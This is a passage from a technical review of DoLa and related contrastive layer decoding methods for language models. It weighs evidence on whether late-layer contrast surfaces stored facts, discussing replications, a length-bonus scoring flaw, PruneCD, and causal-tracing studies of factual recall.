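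Liu and colleagues describe the older, two-model form of contrastive decoding as subtracting the frequency component, and say that such methods have made text more varied and accurate. When they lowered $\lambda$ directly in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, its score on school-level mathematics improved. The score fell when they raised $\lambda$ or pushed the state in a random direction by a matching amount. So a change that favours rarer words in general, without selecting for any particular fact, can raise a model's accuracy. An average gain from layer contrast could arise in the same way.

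Stolfo and colleagues also studied entropy neurons, which they found in models including GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B. These neurons lengthen the running state in directions that the output matrix almost ignores. The final layer normalisation rescales the state by its size, so the extra length shrinks all the logits together. This evens out the token probabilities but hardly changes their ranking. Stolfo and colleagues interpret this as a hedge. One such neuron in GPT-2 Small makes the model do slightly worse when it is right and much less badly when it is confidently wrong.

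A change that leaves the final ranking alone can completely upset the ranking after contrast. Take the simplest case, where the layers between the early one and the final one do nothing except multiply every logit $z(x)$ by a factor $s$. The contrast score is then

$$\mathcal{F}(x) = (s-1)\,z(x) + \text{constant}$$

If $s$ is greater than 1, the model has become more confident and contrast keeps the same ranking. If $s$ is less than 1, the model has become less confident and contrast reverses the ranking, so it chooses the least probable token that clears the threshold. For example, suppose $s$ is 0.5 and three tokens have early probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Their final probabilities are 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The ratios of final to early probability are 0.75, 1.40 and 1.98, so contrast chooses the third token, although it is the least probable at both layers.

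No real model does only this between two layers. Other late computation often sharpens the prediction, and contrast depends on the net change over all the layers in between. We can't tell from Stolfo and colleagues' neurons or Liu and colleagues' vector how many of DoLa's choices come from such effects. But they show that late growth has causes other than recall, and that some of these are strongest when the model is unsure, which is also when contrast is most likely to change its answer.

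On TruthfulQA, Chuang and colleagues also tested a version of DoLa that uses the same early layer for every token. For LLaMA-7B, they used validation data to choose layer 30 of 32, and MC3 rose to 40.0 per cent, compared with 32.1 for DoLa itself. For LLaMA-13B, they chose layer 38 of 40, and the fixed layer again did better. In these two models, the changes made by the last two layers were enough for the whole gain. Those changes could be late recall of facts, but they could equally be late adjustments of frequency and confidence. The pattern did not extend to the 33B and 65B models, where the layers chosen using each half of the data were far apart.

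*The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a study of confident errors, doubts the retrieval view but does not accept this alternative. It argues that a wrong answer's growing lead in the late layers is not a superficial bias that can be subtracted, and that contrast merely adds noise.

### Results on small models

If contrast only rewards words that rise late, it should lower accuracy wherever a late rise doesn't go with truth. Chuang and colleagues found such a case when they applied DoLa to the small model GPT-2 Medium. Its score on FACTOR's news items fell from 41.0 to 22.2 per cent, and on the Wikipedia items from 31.6 to 20.9. The changes on TruthfulQA were smaller, with MC1 falling from 23.5 to 22.9 and MC3 from 20.0 to 16.4.

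Random guessing would score 25 per cent on FACTOR, and GPT-2 Medium with DoLa scored below that on both sets. The shortfall on the almost 3,000 Wikipedia items is too large to be chance. The contrasted scores leaned slightly towards the false sentences.

Gera, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Bad Advice*, had already reported a similar problem with a method they call autocontrastive decoding. They worked with GPT-2 Medium and the smaller GPT-Neo-125M. They trained a new output step for each even-numbered layer instead of using the logit lens, and kept the rest of the model fixed. In GPT-2 Medium, they then contrasted layer 24 with layer 12. They wanted to improve the quality of the text rather than its factual accuracy, and reasoned that the tokens a weaker, early layer ranks highest are often best avoided.

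The method worked well for that purpose. GPT-2 Medium's greedy output on Wikipedia prompts became much less repetitive, with its diversity score rising from 0.21 to 0.75, and stayed slightly closer to the topic. On LAMBADA, a test where predicting a passage's last word requires the wider passage, accuracy rose from 43 to 55 per cent. GPT-2 XL, which has over four times as many parameters, scored 51 per cent.

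Yet Gera and colleagues list as a limitation that, "anecdotally", the method can also increase hallucination. They give no count, so this is weak evidence on its own. Their broader interpretation matters more for the dispute. On an ordinary sample of Wikipedia text, the method did not improve the model's overall ability to predict the next word. They suggest that contrast strengthens behaviours specific to the higher layers, such as using distant context, but also brings in other biases. This is close to the late-preference view, although they do not claim that contrast favours words regardless of truth. The LAMBADA gain is also hard to attribute to the logit lens's bias, because they did not use the lens. Late growth can carry real information, which on LAMBADA comes mainly from the passage the model is given.

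Chuang and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and these to model size. They think a small model learns so few facts that its layers do not differ enough for contrast to help.

This reply explains why GPT-2 Medium did not gain, but it doesn't explain very well why it lost so much. Without contrast, the model chose the true news sentence 41 per cent of the time, so its probabilities carried some information about which sentence was true. Contrast could have left that information alone even if it found no extra facts to bring out. The formula suggests why it did not. If two layers make similar predictions, all the growth factors are close to 1. Dividing one layer's probabilities by the other's removes whatever the two have in common, including what both have right, so small differences decide the ranking.

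Still, both views can explain the effect of size. Large models gain more because they hold more facts, on the retrieval view, while on the late-preference view they may gain more because their late changes are more often right. Only a comparison within one model that sorts questions by whether the model holds the answer could separate the two views.

### Gains that have nothing to do with facts

If contrast rewards any late growth, it should sometimes help with tasks that require no recall. Sun, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models*, adapted DoLa to FLAN-T5, a family of Google models in which one network reads the prompt and another writes the answer. They tested it on IFEval, whose instructions a program can check, such as using a certain word or ending with a certain phrase. Their version adds the contrast to the final scores instead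 of replacing the scores with it.

One instruction required the word "lacking". At layer 12 of FLAN-T5-Large's 24 decoder layers, the word ranked 3,992nd among the possible next tokens. It was still 180th at layer 22, then rose to fifth at the final layer. Contrast moved it to first place, and the model followed the instruction. The word was in the prompt, so the model did not need to recall it from its training.

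The words that ranked second and third after contrast were "generally" and "both". They had ranked 12th and 8th at the final layer, up from 106th and 66th at layer 22, and contrast promoted them past tokens that the final layer preferred. All three top words had risen late, but the instruction required only the first.

Another example had the opposite result. FLAN-T5-XL was asked to write a blog post for an ice hockey team and end it with the words "Naomi thanks you for reading." With normal decoding it wrote only that sentence. With contrast it wrote a more natural opening but left out the required ending. Sun and colleagues explain that contrast gave the ending little help because the middle and final layers both supported it, while the final layers added fluent text that the middle layers lacked. This reverses Chuang and colleagues' premise, because here fluency arrived late and the correct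 output was already present earlier.

Overall, the method did little to help FLAN-T5. The smallest model's score rose from 20.4 to 22.9 per cent, the Large model's barely moved, and the Base and XL models each lost more than 3 points. Sun and colleagues attribute this to T5's design, in which the layers that generate text each take in fresh information from the prompt, making a middle layer's prediction unstable. LLaMA's layers may behave more regularly, so the averages are weak evidence about DoLa on the models it was meant for. The two examples are more useful because they show how the same rule can help or harm. In one it promoted a required word that rose late, and in the other it displaced a required sentence that did not.

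## Whether the gains hold up on other models and with corrected scoring

Chuang and colleagues measured nearly all of DoLa's gains on LLaMA models. If the gains come from stored facts that the late layers bring forward, they should also appear on other models, which store facts too. They may not appear there if they depend on how LLaMA's layers in particular behave, or on how the test adds up its scores.

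### Ten models from seven families

In *Steering off Course*, Patrick Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on the original LLaMA-7B, on a small and a large version of each of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2, and on Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They used the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, with six worked examples before each question, and the news items of FACTOR.

They searched over DoLa's two settings, the range of early layers and the plausibility threshold. For the smaller models, they tried drawing the early layer from the lower half, the middle half, the upper half or all of the layers. For models of 70 billion parameters or more, they tried each quarter. They compared these ranges with the threshold at 0.1, kept the best one, and then tried thresholds from 0 to 0.9, which makes nine combinations per model on each test. They reported the best combination, chosen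 on the same questions used to score it. This favours DoLa, because the best of nine will often look good by luck. The table gives percentages, with normal decoding first and DoLa second.

| Model | TruthfulQA, MC1 | TruthfulQA, MC2 | FACTOR, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
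| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

Only LLaMA-7B and Pythia gained clearly on TruthfulQA, and Pythia lost three points on FACTOR. An MC1 score near 30 per cent on 817 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so most of the small changes could be due to chance. Qwen 2 72B's losses of 5 points on MC1 and 17 on MC2 are harder to attribute to chance, especially after a search that favoured DoLa. *The Alignment Paradox* also reports no meaningful net gain from the 24 configurations of layer contrast it tested on confident answers.

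The retest's appendix gives normal-decoding scores for three of the models that differ from those in the table above. The difference matters for Qwen 2 7B, where the appendix's MC1 score of 35.5 would turn DoLa's loss into a gain of about two points. But the table is probably right, because all three of the appendix's normal-decoding scores for that model exactly match the scores for DoLa with the lower half of the layers. The most likely explanation is a copying error.

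LLaMA-7B needed different thresholds for its gains on TruthfulQA and FACTOR. On TruthfulQA, its MC1 score was 25.7 with normal decoding, 31.8 with the threshold at 0, which lets every token through, and 25.5 at the usual 0.1. On FACTOR, it scored 58.5 with normal decoding, 58.8 at 0 and 62.5 at 0.1.

The threshold has a different effect in a multiple-choice test, where the model must score every token of a prewritten answer. Chuang and colleagues raised the score for tokens below the threshold from minus infinity to −1000, but one such token can still give a whole answer a very low score. This is a disadvantage on TruthfulQA, where the true answer is often the less expected one. It may help on FACTOR, because the altered detail that makes a sentence false is often an improbable token.

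But such a penalty would lower the scores of improbable tokens even without contrast, and neither team tested the threshold alone. With the threshold off, contrast added only 0.3 points to LLaMA-7B's FACTOR score. A defender of DoLa could reply that contrast needs the threshold because the growth factors of very improbable tokens are unreliable, and the results fit either explanation.

The retest's scores for LLaMA-7B with no threshold (31.8, 52.0 and 28.0 on the three TruthfulQA measures) also nearly match the softmax scores in the DoLa paper's appendix (31.9, 52.2 and 28.2). The paper reports a threshold of 0.1, but the match suggests that its TruthfulQA run effectively had none.

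### A bonus for long answers

The LLaMA-7B row gives the corrected MC2 score of 52 per cent found in the retest. The DoLa paper's main table gives 63.8 per cent because its scoring left out one step.

An answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. With normal decoding, these are log probabilities, which are never above zero, so an extra token can't raise the total. The same is true of DoLa's log probabilities after softmax. But for the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, Chuang and colleagues left out softmax and added up the raw growth scores $\mathcal{F}$. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues found that these scores were all positive, so every extra token raised the total and long answers had an advantage.

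The size of the advantage is easy to work out when the early layer is flat, meaning that it gives every token in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens the same probability, $1/V$. Then

$$\mathcal{F}(x) = \log\frac{q_N(x)}{1/V} = \log q_N(x) + \log V$$

LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so $\log V$ is about 10.4. If the early layer gives every token the same probability, the raw score is the ordinary log-probability plus 10.4 for each token in the answer. Suppose a false answer has four tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the true answer has ten tokens at 0.3 each. Normal scoring gives the false answer −2.8 and the true one −12.0, so the false answer wins. The raw scores are about 39 and 92, so the true answer wins, even though the early layer has contributed no information about the question.

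Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues then gave a similar bonus to models with no contrast. They shifted the final layer's logits so that all were positive, added 20 to each, and summed them without applying softmax. The table shows MC2 scores in per cent.

| Model | Normal decoding | DoLa with softmax | DoLa without softmax | No contrast, length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 40.6 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
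| Pythia 6.9B | 37.2 | 52.5 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8 | 48.8 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 62.8 | 64.3 |
| OLMo 7B | 39.6 | 39.5 | 61.2 | 51.9 |

DoLa's apparent gain of about 15 points on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B disappears when softmax is applied. On MC1, the length bonus alone did at least as well as uncorrected DoLa on all ten models. The bonus raises TruthfulQA scores because the right answer is sometimes the longest. FACTOR's false sentences are near-copies of the true ones and have similar lengths, so the bonus can have little effect there.

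Chuang and colleagues report the LLaMA-7B scores with and without softmax in their appendix, and explain that they left softmax out for this test because the scores were better without it. They did not identify length as the reason for the better scores. With softmax, the MC2 gain is 11.6 points instead of 23.2, and the MC3 gain is 9.0 instead of 12.9. The MC1 gain hardly changes, at 6.3 points instead of 6.6. So length does not explain all of DoLa's gain on LLaMA-7B, although it explains most of the apparent gain on the newer models.

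### Answers the model writes itself

The scoring fault does not affect DoLa's gain on open-ended TruthfulQA, because that test does not compare sums over answers of different lengths. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues did not rerun it, because it needed a GPT-3 judge that OpenAI no longer offers. The *PruneCD* team ran it on four newer models trained to follow instructions, using publicly available judges fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B.

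The table gives scores in per cent, with normal decoding first and DoLa second. The third column of scores estimates how often the informative replies were true, assuming that the judge rated every uninformative reply truthful, as it does with "I have no comment". TriviaQA has 11,313 trivia questions, which the model answers without answer options to choose from.

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Informative replies that were true | TriviaQA |
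|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.9 → 79.1 | 42.0 → 66.5 | 73 → 69 | 67.0 → 67.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.8 → 72.0 | 44.7 → 74.2 | 66 → 62 | 52.3 → 52.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 73.4 → 57.3 | 51.3 → 89.2 | 48 → 52 | 33.4 → 33.4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 78.2 → 78.1 | 76.5 → 91.1 | 72 → 76 | 65.6 → 65.5 |

The team's combined score, the product of the first two percentages, rose by 11 to 16 points on all four models, so by that measure the 2023 result holds up. But the models gained by answering more often, as LLaMA-33B did in the original experiments. Their accuracy on the questions they answered fell slightly for two models and rose slightly for the other two.

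The extra answers may come from DoLa's repetition penalty rather than from contrast. The penalty lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared, and the TruthfulQA prompt contains the words "I have no comment". If the penalty covers the prompt as well as the answer, it makes that reply less likely.

The TriviaQA column is the more direct test of the retrieval view. Its questions are ordinary, the models had to write their own answers instead of ranking given ones, and a correct answer usually requires recall. DoLa changed the scores by at most 0.3 points there and by at most 0.4 points on Natural Questions, a similar set of 3,610 questions. If contrast regularly brought out facts that these models hold but fail to state, some of those facts should have appeared in these answers.

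### Why most models did not respond

Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues attribute the missing gains to the layers at which answers appear. Using the logit lens on TruthfulQA, they plotted the probabilities of correct answers, incorrect answers and the top-ranked token at each layer. The probabilities of correct and incorrect answers were both low through many of the layers, then began to rise sharply at the same layer. The researchers took the idea for this measurement from earlier work on multiple-choice questions, which had found that each model starts to promote the answer tokens at particular layers.

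This differs from the Seattle example, in which the wrong answer is already probable in early layers and the right one catches up later. If Seattle and Olympia are equally improbable until layer 20 and then rise together, contrasting the final layer with one below layer 20 leaves their ranking unchanged.

*PruneCD* measured how flat the early predictions are by running Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 TriviaQA prompts and computing the entropy of each prediction, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The final layer averaged 1.37. The early layers that DoLa used averaged 11.75, and the maximum for this model's 128,256-token vocabulary is 11.76. On average, fewer than one of the early layer's 25 most probable tokens was also in the final layer's top 25.

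A nearly uniform early layer explains why some scores in the retest did not change. With softmax in place and no threshold, Llama 3 8B had an MC2 score of 48.84 per cent both with and without DoLa. This result provides little evidence for either view, because a contrast that leaves the ranking unchanged cannot bring out facts or promote falsehoods. It does count against DoLa as a general remedy, and it means the retrieval view needs evidence from models on which contrast has an effect.

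The same-layer finding has weaknesses as an explanation. It comes from curves averaged over a whole benchmark, with no statistic for how often the two kinds of answer rise together on individual questions. Two tokens can also start rising at the same layer but grow by different factors. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues describe the same pattern in the plots for every model in the retest, so it does not explain why LLaMA-7B and Pythia gained.

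They looked for a cause and did not find one. One candidate was a second stage of training on higher-quality text, which makers of recent models often add. They compared versions of OLMo saved at the end of each stage and saw no important difference. The spike was already there after 100 billion of the 2.75 trillion training tokens. Differences in model design, such as the number of layers or vocabulary size, showed no pattern either. The one exception was Gemma 2 9B, which learned partly by imitating a larger model and gave its top token a probability near 1 even in early layers.

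They also measured how strongly each model's running state resists the corrections its layers add. This resistance starts to increase at about the layer where the answer tokens spike, which differs between models. They conclude that a method relying on one such pattern will be unreliable.

Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only a few layer blocks, although the results were similar across them. They also say that newer models might behave differently and that they lacked the resources for controlled experiments on the cause. They left out FACTOR's Wikipedia items, which matter.

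### What DoLa's own control runs show

Chuang and colleagues ran several variants of DoLa to check that its parts were necessary. The length bonus affects how much we can learn from some of these runs.

Contrasting with layer 0, the embedding layer, kept most of DoLa's MC3 gain on TruthfulQA. It also kept most of the MC1 gain for LLaMA-7B, which scored 31.6, compared with 32.2 for DoLa and 25.6 for normal decoding. The three larger models scored within a point of DoLa on MC1. This could happen whether contrast brings out facts or only favours words that rise late, because growth from layer 0 includes every fact the model recalls and everything else it works out from the sentence.

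But a length bonus alone could explain the embedding-layer result. Chuang and colleagues left out softmax for this test, which gave their run such a bonus. It scored 31.6, 61.7 and 30.1 on MC1, MC2 and MC3. In the retest, LLaMA-7B with a length bonus and no contrast scored 31.8, 61.5 and 30.0. The agreement may be partly luck, because Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues chose the size of their bonus to give the highest scores. Still, the embedding-layer run is poor evidence for either view until somebody repeats it with softmax.

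Layer 30, the fixed early layer that beat DoLa on MC3 for LLaMA-7B, also beat it on MC1 (34.5 against 32.2) and MC2 (68.3 against 63.8). On the 33B and 65B models, the fixed layers scored 27.9 and 29.3 on MC1, worse than normal decoding. On FACTOR, fixed layers between 2 and 10 did slightly better than DoLa in all but one comparison. These results undermine the idea that the early layer must change from token to token to match the point where a fact appears. Chuang and colleagues kept the changing layer because it was less sensitive to the data. The best fixed layer was 10 on one sample of school mathematics problems and 2 on another.

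The last control picked the early layer at random. The table gives accuracy on FACTOR's Wikipedia items, in per cent.

| Model | Normal decoding | Random early layers | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 58.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 62.6 | 54.8 | 66.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 69.5 | 66.1 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 72.2 | 67.2 | 72.4 |

The paper describes contrasting with a randomly chosen earlier layer as worse than normal decoding. This holds for the three larger models, but the smallest gained a point on the Wikipedia items and 1.7 on the news items. The losses on the larger models show that the choice of layer matters, so the late-preference view cannot explain DoLa's FACTOR gains by assuming that any earlier layer would have worked.

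This doesn't show that DoLa's rule finds the layer where facts enter. Sakai and colleagues found that on TruthfulQA the rule picked layer 16 of LLaMA-7B, the lowest layer it could choose from, in over 80 per cent of cases. *PruneCD* reports that on Llama 3.1 8B the rule settled on layer 16 when choosing from the upper half of the layers and on layer 0 when choosing from the lower half. DoLa is therefore often close to the fixed-layer variant. It may do better than random choice only because its choice of layer is steadier, since random choice compares neighbouring tokens in a sentence with different layers, which adds noise to their scores.

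### Whether a better early layer rescues contrast

If the early layers' predictions are nearly flat, a supporter of contrast can say that the principle is sound but DoLa uses a poor contrast. *PruneCD* (November 2025) instead runs the model a second time with a few layers removed, for example layers 6, 7, 9 and 12, and contrasts the full model with this pruned copy. The copy still uses the upper layers, so its predictions are sharp. On average, their entropy was 2.27, and 15.5 of the copy's top 25 tokens were also in the full model's top 25.

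To decide which layers to skip, the team removed them one at a time and kept those whose removal lowered the MC1 score on TruthfulQA validation questions the most. They took these to be the layers most responsible for factual knowledge. The score for each token is

$$\log p_{\text{full}}(x) - \lambda \log p_{\text{pruned}}(x)$$

with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.3 on question-answering tasks other than TruthfulQA, where it was 1.0 to 1.5. DoLa corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 1. A small $\lambda$ makes contrast much more cautious. Suppose the damaged copy prefers token $a$ to token $b$ by 10 to 1. With a $\lambda$ of 1, $b$ overtakes $a$ as soon as the full model's preference is weaker than 10 to 1. With a $\lambda$ of 0.2, the full model's preference must be weaker than $10^{0.2}$, or about 1.6 to 1.

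The results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent, were as follows.

| Test | Normal decoding | DoLa | PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 38.6 | 38.7 | 42.8 |
| TriviaQA | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 37.3 | 37.6 |
| StrategyQA | 75.4 | 73.4 | 76.6 |
| School mathematics | 77.2 | 78.2 | 81.4 |

PruneCD beat DoLa on every test here, which supports the complaint about flat early layers. The results give weaker support to the retrieval view. The largest gains came on TruthfulQA, whose validation questions PruneCD used to pick the layers, and on mathematics, which depends more on reasoning than on recall. On TriviaQA, PruneCD gained 0.5 to 1.1 points over normal decoding on each of the four models, a small but consistent improvement that may well be real. On Mistral, the MC2 score fell from 65.1 to 60.4.

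On open-ended TruthfulQA, PruneCD raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers rated informative from 42 to 85 per cent, and the share rated truthful from 89 to 93 per cent. The team notes that the model often wrote "I have no comment" followed by a short reason, and that the judges rated such replies both truthful and informative. Some of the gain therefore comes from giving reasons for refusing to answer.

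Sakai and colleagues kept the single early layer but tried three rules for choosing it, which picked the layer whose attention weights differed most from the final layer's, were most spread out, or were most concentrated. The last rule worked best on LLaMA-7B. It scored 62.8 on MC2 and 36.5 on MC3, compared with 56.5 and 30.5 for DoLa, though it was about a point lower on MC1. It mostly chose layers 22 to 30, which fits the success of the fixed layer 30 on the same model.

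Sakai and colleagues also report TruthfulQA gains on newer models, including for plain DoLa, which conflicts with the retest. On Mistral 7B v0.1, the version in both studies, they found that DoLa raised MC1 from 30.8 to 35.1, while Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues found no change. The most likely reason for the difference is scoring, because Sakai and colleagues say they followed DoLa's evaluation procedure, which leaves out softmax on this test. But this remains a guess, since their DoLa scores for LLaMA-7B match neither of the two versions in the 2023 appendix.

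On Mistral, DoLa and all three attention rules scored between 35.0 and 35.1 on MC1 and between 56.3 and 56.4 on MC2, even though one rule selects for spread-out attention and another for concentrated attention. The scores on Llama 3.1 8B are also nearly equal. If the choice of early layer makes no difference, the gain probably does not come from anything in that layer. Flat early layers combined with a length bonus would produce this result.

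Their FACTOR results are the best recent evidence in DoLa's favour. On the Wikipedia items, DoLa raised Mistral 7B from 60.6 to 64.6 per cent, Llama 3.1 8B from 63.9 to 67.4, Llama 3.2 3B from 56.5 to 61.6, and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, from 54.6 to 58.5. A length bonus is unlikely to explain these gains. On the news items, the first three models gained half a point or less, which agrees with the retest. Gains on Wikipedia but not on news fit the retrieval view if the models learned much more of the Wikipedia text in training.

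The plausibility threshold could also be responsible, since it penalises improbable details whether or not contrast contributes anything. This is a serious possibility for Llama 3.1 8B, because DoLa drew its early layer from the upper half of the stack, where *PruneCD* found nearly flat predictions in the instruction-following version of the model. With DoLa, Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, fell from 52.4 to 40.4 per cent on the Wikipedia items and from 67.7 to 46.5 per cent on the news items, and none of the attention rules prevented the loss.

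Sakai and colleagues also compared which TruthfulQA questions two of the methods got right on LLaMA-33B. By the MC1 measure, DoLa got 261 right and the rule that looks for spread-out attention got 237, but only 150 questions were answered correctly by both. Changing the early layer therefore substantially changed which questions were answered correctly. We would expect more overlap if contrast were bringing out a fixed set of facts, although different facts might emerge at different layers.

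## At which layer right and wrong answers appear

Researchers use two kinds of measurement to locate a fact in a network, and discussions of layer contrast often treat them as one. The first finds where the network recalls the fact by damaging or repairing one part at a time and checking whether the right answer disappears or returns. The second finds where the answer becomes readable as a word by using a lens to rank words at each layer and noting when the answer reaches the top. The two methods can identify different layers.

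Suppose a network recalls at layer 10 that Washington State's capital is Olympia, but stores this in the vector for the word "State" in a form the output step cannot decode. At layer 20, attention moves it to the last token of the prompt, and by layer 28 Olympia has a probability of 0.30. A repair experiment would place the recall at layer 10, while the logit lens would place it at a layer in the twenties. DoLa uses only the decoded probabilities that the lens uses, so contrasting the final layer with layer 16 would favour Olympia in the same way if the network had recalled the fact at layer 25.

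Later layers also may not use a word that a lens can read at an earlier layer. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) repeats a long-standing caution that probes measure whether information is available, not whether it causes the output, and this applies to a lens too.

### Where the network recalls a fact

The main repair experiment is causal tracing, which adds noise and restores states. Meng and colleagues used it on GPT-2 XL. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave their model the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". It gave Seattle a probability of 0.923, which fell to 0.001 when they added noise to "The Space Needle". They also point out that researchers usually restore several adjacent layers at once, ten in this example, so a result for "layer 15" often covers the layers around it too.

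Meng and colleagues found strong effects at the subject's last token and, in the high layers, at the prompt's last token. They thought the second effect unsurprising because the prediction comes directly from there. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward networks recovered up to 6.6 points of the lost probability, while restoring attention recovered at most 1.6.

Meng and colleagues then restored the subject's state while keeping later feed-forward networks damaged. Restoring it at the lowest layers no longer had an effect, but at higher layers most of the effect remained. This suggests that the feed-forward networks in between recall the fact, and that the subject's vector already carries it in the layers above.

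*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes factual recall in three steps. First, feed-forward networks in the early layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation, such as "is the capital of", then moves to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention at that token extracts the attribute that fits the relation.

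Their tests support the first and last steps. Replacing the subject's vector with an earlier, less enriched version cut successful extractions by up to half. When they read the subject's vector through the output step just before a successful extraction, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average, but the attention step then put it first. So the network already held the information it needed at a point where a lens would not have shown the answer, and extraction involved much more than copying the top word from one token to another.

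Both studies used GPT models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the work on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 12 to 48 layers. For each model, they took 100 facts that it completed correctly and ran three experiments at the subject's last token. In the first, they restored states after adding noise, as Meng and colleagues had. In the second, they kept the restored state but damaged one module. In the third, they blocked all of a module's output for five layers in a row, then counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were still related to the subject.

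In the restoration experiment, the strongest effects came from early layers in every model family. In GPT and LLaMA models, these effects were in the feed-forward networks. The Qwen models, and the DeepSeek models built from Qwen, also showed large effects in early attention. These attention effects were most concentrated in the fourth layer of the two 28-layer models in the main comparison. Blocking showed a similar difference between the families.

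The damage experiment gave a conflicting result. The table shows the percentage of the restoration effect that disappeared when Choe and colleagues damaged the layers where it was most concentrated.

| Model | Attention damaged | Feed-forward damaged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3 | 69.5 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 10.8 | 89.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 1.5B | −0.1 | 83.6 |

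By this measure, feed-forward networks matter most in all four models, and attention hardly matters in the Qwen models. Choe and colleagues think the damage fails to suppress attention because information can reach the same token by other routes. They trust the blocking experiment more.

An older result suggests another explanation. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found a strong effect of early attention in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They attributed it to the model assembling a name from its tokens, and a further test suggested that attention was not important for recalling facts about the subject. The same could be true of Qwen. A network that cannot put "Space" and "Needle" together will not produce words related to the Space Needle, so blocking early attention would reduce such words even if that attention stored no facts.

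There are also exceptions within families. Blocking early attention hurt LLaMA 3.2 3B most, but the larger LLaMA 3.1 8B followed the GPT pattern, and one of the distilled DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results. The claim that early layers do much of the recalling is therefore better supported than the claim about which module does it. "Early" is a loose term here, since GPT-2 XL's peak is at layer 15 of 48, which Meng and colleagues called a middle layer.

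### What early recall does to the premise

Chuang and colleagues assumed that the later layers add factual knowledge. If the subject's vector already holds the facts a third of the way up the model, that assumption is wrong as stated, at least for facts about a named subject. The upper layers mostly move facts and make them readable.

Early recall at the subject weakens the explanation of DoLa more than it weakens DoLa itself, because a fact recalled there, such as the location of the Space Needle, can still reach the last token late. Supporters of the retrieval view can restate their premise as "facts arrive late at the last token" without losing anything the method needs.

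But the restated premise makes a late rise much less distinctive of facts. If contrast detects arrival at the last token, it will detect anything that attention carries there late, including a word from the prompt, an answer the model has already given or a false statement somebody else made. The original premise at least gave a reason to think that the late layers specialised in facts.

### Deciding on an answer and showing it

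Multiple-choice questions separate the two layers more cleanly, because the answer is a single letter. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues studied three models, including the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct. They gave the model the same question with its options in two orders, so that the right answer was A in one prompt and B in the other. They then ran the first prompt but replaced the last token's state at one layer with the state from the second prompt. If the inserted state already contained the choice, the model would answer B.

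On the simplest task, Olmo had to give the letter for a colour stated in the prompt. The swap first changed its choice at layer 24, and a single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) was responsible. Through the logit lens, though, the letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that a choice takes a couple of layers of processing before it raises the word's score.

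The layers after 24 mostly raised the score of the letter the network had already selected. Feed-forward networks raised all four letters together, and attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 widened the gap between the selected letter and the rest. If DoLa's early layer were layer 25, contrast would therefore favour a letter that had already been selected. Wiegreffe and colleagues examined only questions the models got right, so they do not show that later layers raise a wrong letter in the same way, but the mechanism they describe includes no check of whether the letter is correct.

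When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle layers gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. The model switched abruptly to the right letters at layer 29, which was also decisive in the swap experiment. Qwen 2.5 1.5B made the same switch at layer 23 of 28. This is the closest match to the Seattle example in these studies. A habitual answer is readable early, the right one replaces it late, and dividing by the early layer's probabilities would help, but the late change is to the format of the answer.

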